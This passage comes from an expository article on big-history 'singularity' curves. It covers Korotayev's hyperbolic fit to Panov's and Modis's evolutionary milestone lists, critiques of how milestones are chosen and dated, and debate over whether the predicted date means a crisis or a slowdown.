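where y is the rate in year t, and t* is the year in which the rate would become infinite. C and β are constants that he estimates from the data. R² is the share of the variation in the rates that the fitted curve accounts for.

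| List | C | β | t* | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

Since β is almost exactly 1, the formula reduces to C divided by the time remaining until t*. With C close to 2, each interval takes up about half the remaining time. Two thousand years before t*, milestones come about once every thousand years, and two hundred years before it they come about once a century. Exponential growth, which is how Kurzweil described the acceleration, never becomes infinite at a fixed date, and an exponential curve accounts for only 28% of the variation in Modis's list.

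Korotayev then checks what the researchers cited by Nazaretyan had found. Snooks had not calculated a date. Kurzweil predicted a singularity in 2045, but he did so by projecting the growth of computing power, not by fitting a curve to the milestones. According to Korotayev's slides in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (2017), Panov calculated a date of 2004 from his list, with a ratio of 2.67 between successive phases. The mid-century date in *Nonlinear Future* therefore doesn't come from Panov's calculation, which gave a date nine years before the first edition.

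Panov and Korotayev obtained dates 23 years apart from essentially the same list. This is possible because most of the milestones are so old that moving t* by a few decades makes almost no difference to them, and only the last few can fix the date. With 2050 in place of 2027, the same regression on Panov's list still gives an R² of about 0.999. Nazaretyan was wrong about what his colleagues had found, but the data are too coarse to distinguish 2027 from 2050, so they don't rule out his date.

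Korotayev's formula for Panov's list can also be read as a forecast. After 1991, the next milestones should have come in about 2010, 2019, 2023 and 2025, each comparable to the rise of the first cities. A defender of the formula could propose the smartphone, the pandemic and the chatbot, and it would be hard to prove them wrong because nobody has defined precisely what counts as a milestone.

### The choice of milestones

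The main objection to the curve stems from this vagueness. People know more about recent events than remote ones and consider the recent ones more important, so any list they draw up will become denser towards their own time. In "The Singularity Is Always Near" (2006), the writer Kevin Kelly similarly argued that people in earlier periods could have drawn charts like Kurzweil's and found a singularity close to their own time.

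The American historian Henry Adams made a similar calculation in 1909. He supposed that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years would give way to an electrical one of about 17, then to one of about four, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. With different assumptions he arrived at 2025. Korotayev notes how close 2025 is to his own date, but the 1921 date suggests that the method can predict an imminent crisis no matter when it is used.

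The lists also narrow in scope as they approach the present. Modis's list begins with the galaxy and the first cells, but from about 30 million years ago it includes only events involving apes and people, such as the appearance of the first orangutan. A biologist who studied beetles would have chosen other events for the same period, and those events might not have come at an accelerating pace.

Korotayev had similar doubts when he first saw the calculations, and he still has many objections to how Panov and Modis chose and dated their milestones. He changed his mind about the curve because the two men had worked without knowing of each other and had used no sources in common. Modis used only Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 sources were by Russian scientists. Their milestone lists also differ a good deal, and only one milestone, the origin of life, has roughly the same name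 and date in both. Neither man had tried to fit Korotayev's equation, yet it fits both lists with almost the same constants.

This is a good reply to the suspicion that one list was copied from the other or adjusted to fit, but it is less effective against a bias that both authors shared. Both were educated people writing around 2000 and looking for the steps that led to their own world. Using different textbooks would not have prevented either from dividing recent history more finely than the distant past.

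The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. Modis dates the extinction of the dinosaurs to 54.6 million years ago, while Panov uses the accepted figure of 66 million. Their dates for the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared, differ by at least 80 million years. Korotayev can say that the pattern survives such errors, but a test that is hardly affected by them cannot show much about the accuracy of a law.

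Part of the agreement is built into the method. The interval to the next milestone cannot exceed the time remaining until t*, so the two must shrink together. If each interval took up a random share of the remaining time, anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths, the fit would still typically give an R² of about 0.99. The real lists fit slightly better. To test whether the acceleration exists outside the lists, researchers would need to define a milestone before looking at any dates, or measure complexity directly.

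### Crisis or slowdown

Even if the curve is real, Korotayev sees no reason to expect a crisis where it becomes vertical. He interprets t* as an approximate inflection point, after which evolution continues but begins to slow. He compares it to the population curve of von Foerster and colleagues, which has almost the same formula. Population growth later fell below that curve without a catastrophe. He believes the wider slowdown has also begun. Modis takes a similar view and places the peak around 2000. David LePoire, who works on the same trends, attributes the slowdown to more expensive energy, limited natural resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the cost of maintaining the environment.

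The comparison with population is looser than the matching formulas suggest. Korotayev explains in an appendix that the population formula gives a total, while the formula for evolution gives a rate of change. The studies he cites as evidence of a general slowdown all date from 2020 or earlier, so they don't cover the rapid progress in artificial intelligence since then, which suggests the opposite.

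Korotayev is a little unfair to Nazaretyan when he lists him among those who take the predicted leap in the speed of technology literally. In the 2017 article Nazaretyan writes that evolution obviously cannot go on following the pattern of the last four billion years. Both men expect the trend to break, but Nazaretyan expects an event comparable to the emergence of life, whereas Korotayev expects a gradual change of pace. The population trend ended without any such event, which favours Korotayev's view but doesn't guarantee that this trend will end the same way.

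Philosophers and historians have long doubted laws of this kind more generally. Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that a trend is not a law, and that a trend lasting thousands of years may change within a decade. His example was population growth, which began to slow about ten years later. Snooks, whose name Nazaretyan attached to the Vertical, later published a chapter titled "Is Singularity a Scientific Concept, or the Metaphysical Construct of Historicism?"

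The vocabulary of synergetics has also been criticized. In *Fashionable Nonsense* (1998), the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont complained that writers on society confuse nonlinear equations with "nonlinear" thinking. They weren't writing about Nazaretyan, but he uses the term differently from mathematicians. Malthus's law of population growth follows from a linear equation, in which growth is proportional to population, while Korotayev's curve follows from a nonlinear one, in which doubling the rate of change makes it accelerate four times as fast. Simply extending that curve past 2027 would still be a "situationally linear" forecast in Nazaretyan's sense, even though it is mathematically nonlinear.

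### Assessments since 2019

Korotayev and LePoire included a posthumous chapter by Nazaretyan in *The 21st Century Singularity and Global Futures* (2020), a collection that also contains Korotayev's case against him. Harper (2020), in *Fresh Look at the Global History*, praised the volume as a model of serious scholarship on a subject that attracts much speculation. Later work in the field has tended to side with Korotayev on the curve. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, for instance, accepts that change has accelerated towards a singularity within decades but does not expect this to continue. Its concern that people may be unable to make good decisions at such speed is close to Nazaretyan's. One of its examples is the supply chains that companies had made as lean as possible before the COVID pandemic severely disrupted them.

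Panov has done the most to keep the theory in use, and he values it for its explanation of past crises. In *Akop Nazaretyan's contributions to the big history research*, a lecture to the Asian Big History Association, Panov (2023) starts from a gap in Darwin's theory. Natural selection explains why living things adapt, but a well-adapted organism need not be complex. Nazaretyan answers that a successful system gradually ruins its own surroundings, and sometimes only a more complex system can survive in what is left.

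Panov gives particular credit to the "rule of redundant diversity", under which the more complex system that follows a crisis already existed in a marginal role before it. In his account, late Stone Age hunters had tamed dogs and grown a few plants, mainly for ritual, long before they killed off the large animals they lived on. When the hunting failed, they could turn to farming. The rule explains progress without supposing that evolution has a goal, and it gives a practical reason to protect variety that looks useless. But nobody can tell beforehand which marginal feature will matter, so the rule is much better at explaining past escapes from crisis than at predicting future ones.

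Panov describes the theory as a "rather approximate qualitative picture" that still needs detail and critical analysis, though he considers it a reliable foundation. He also says it is not known whether the theory can be extended beyond the singularity, because the pace of evolution should soon change and its laws may change too. Part II of *Nonlinear Future* depends on this extension.
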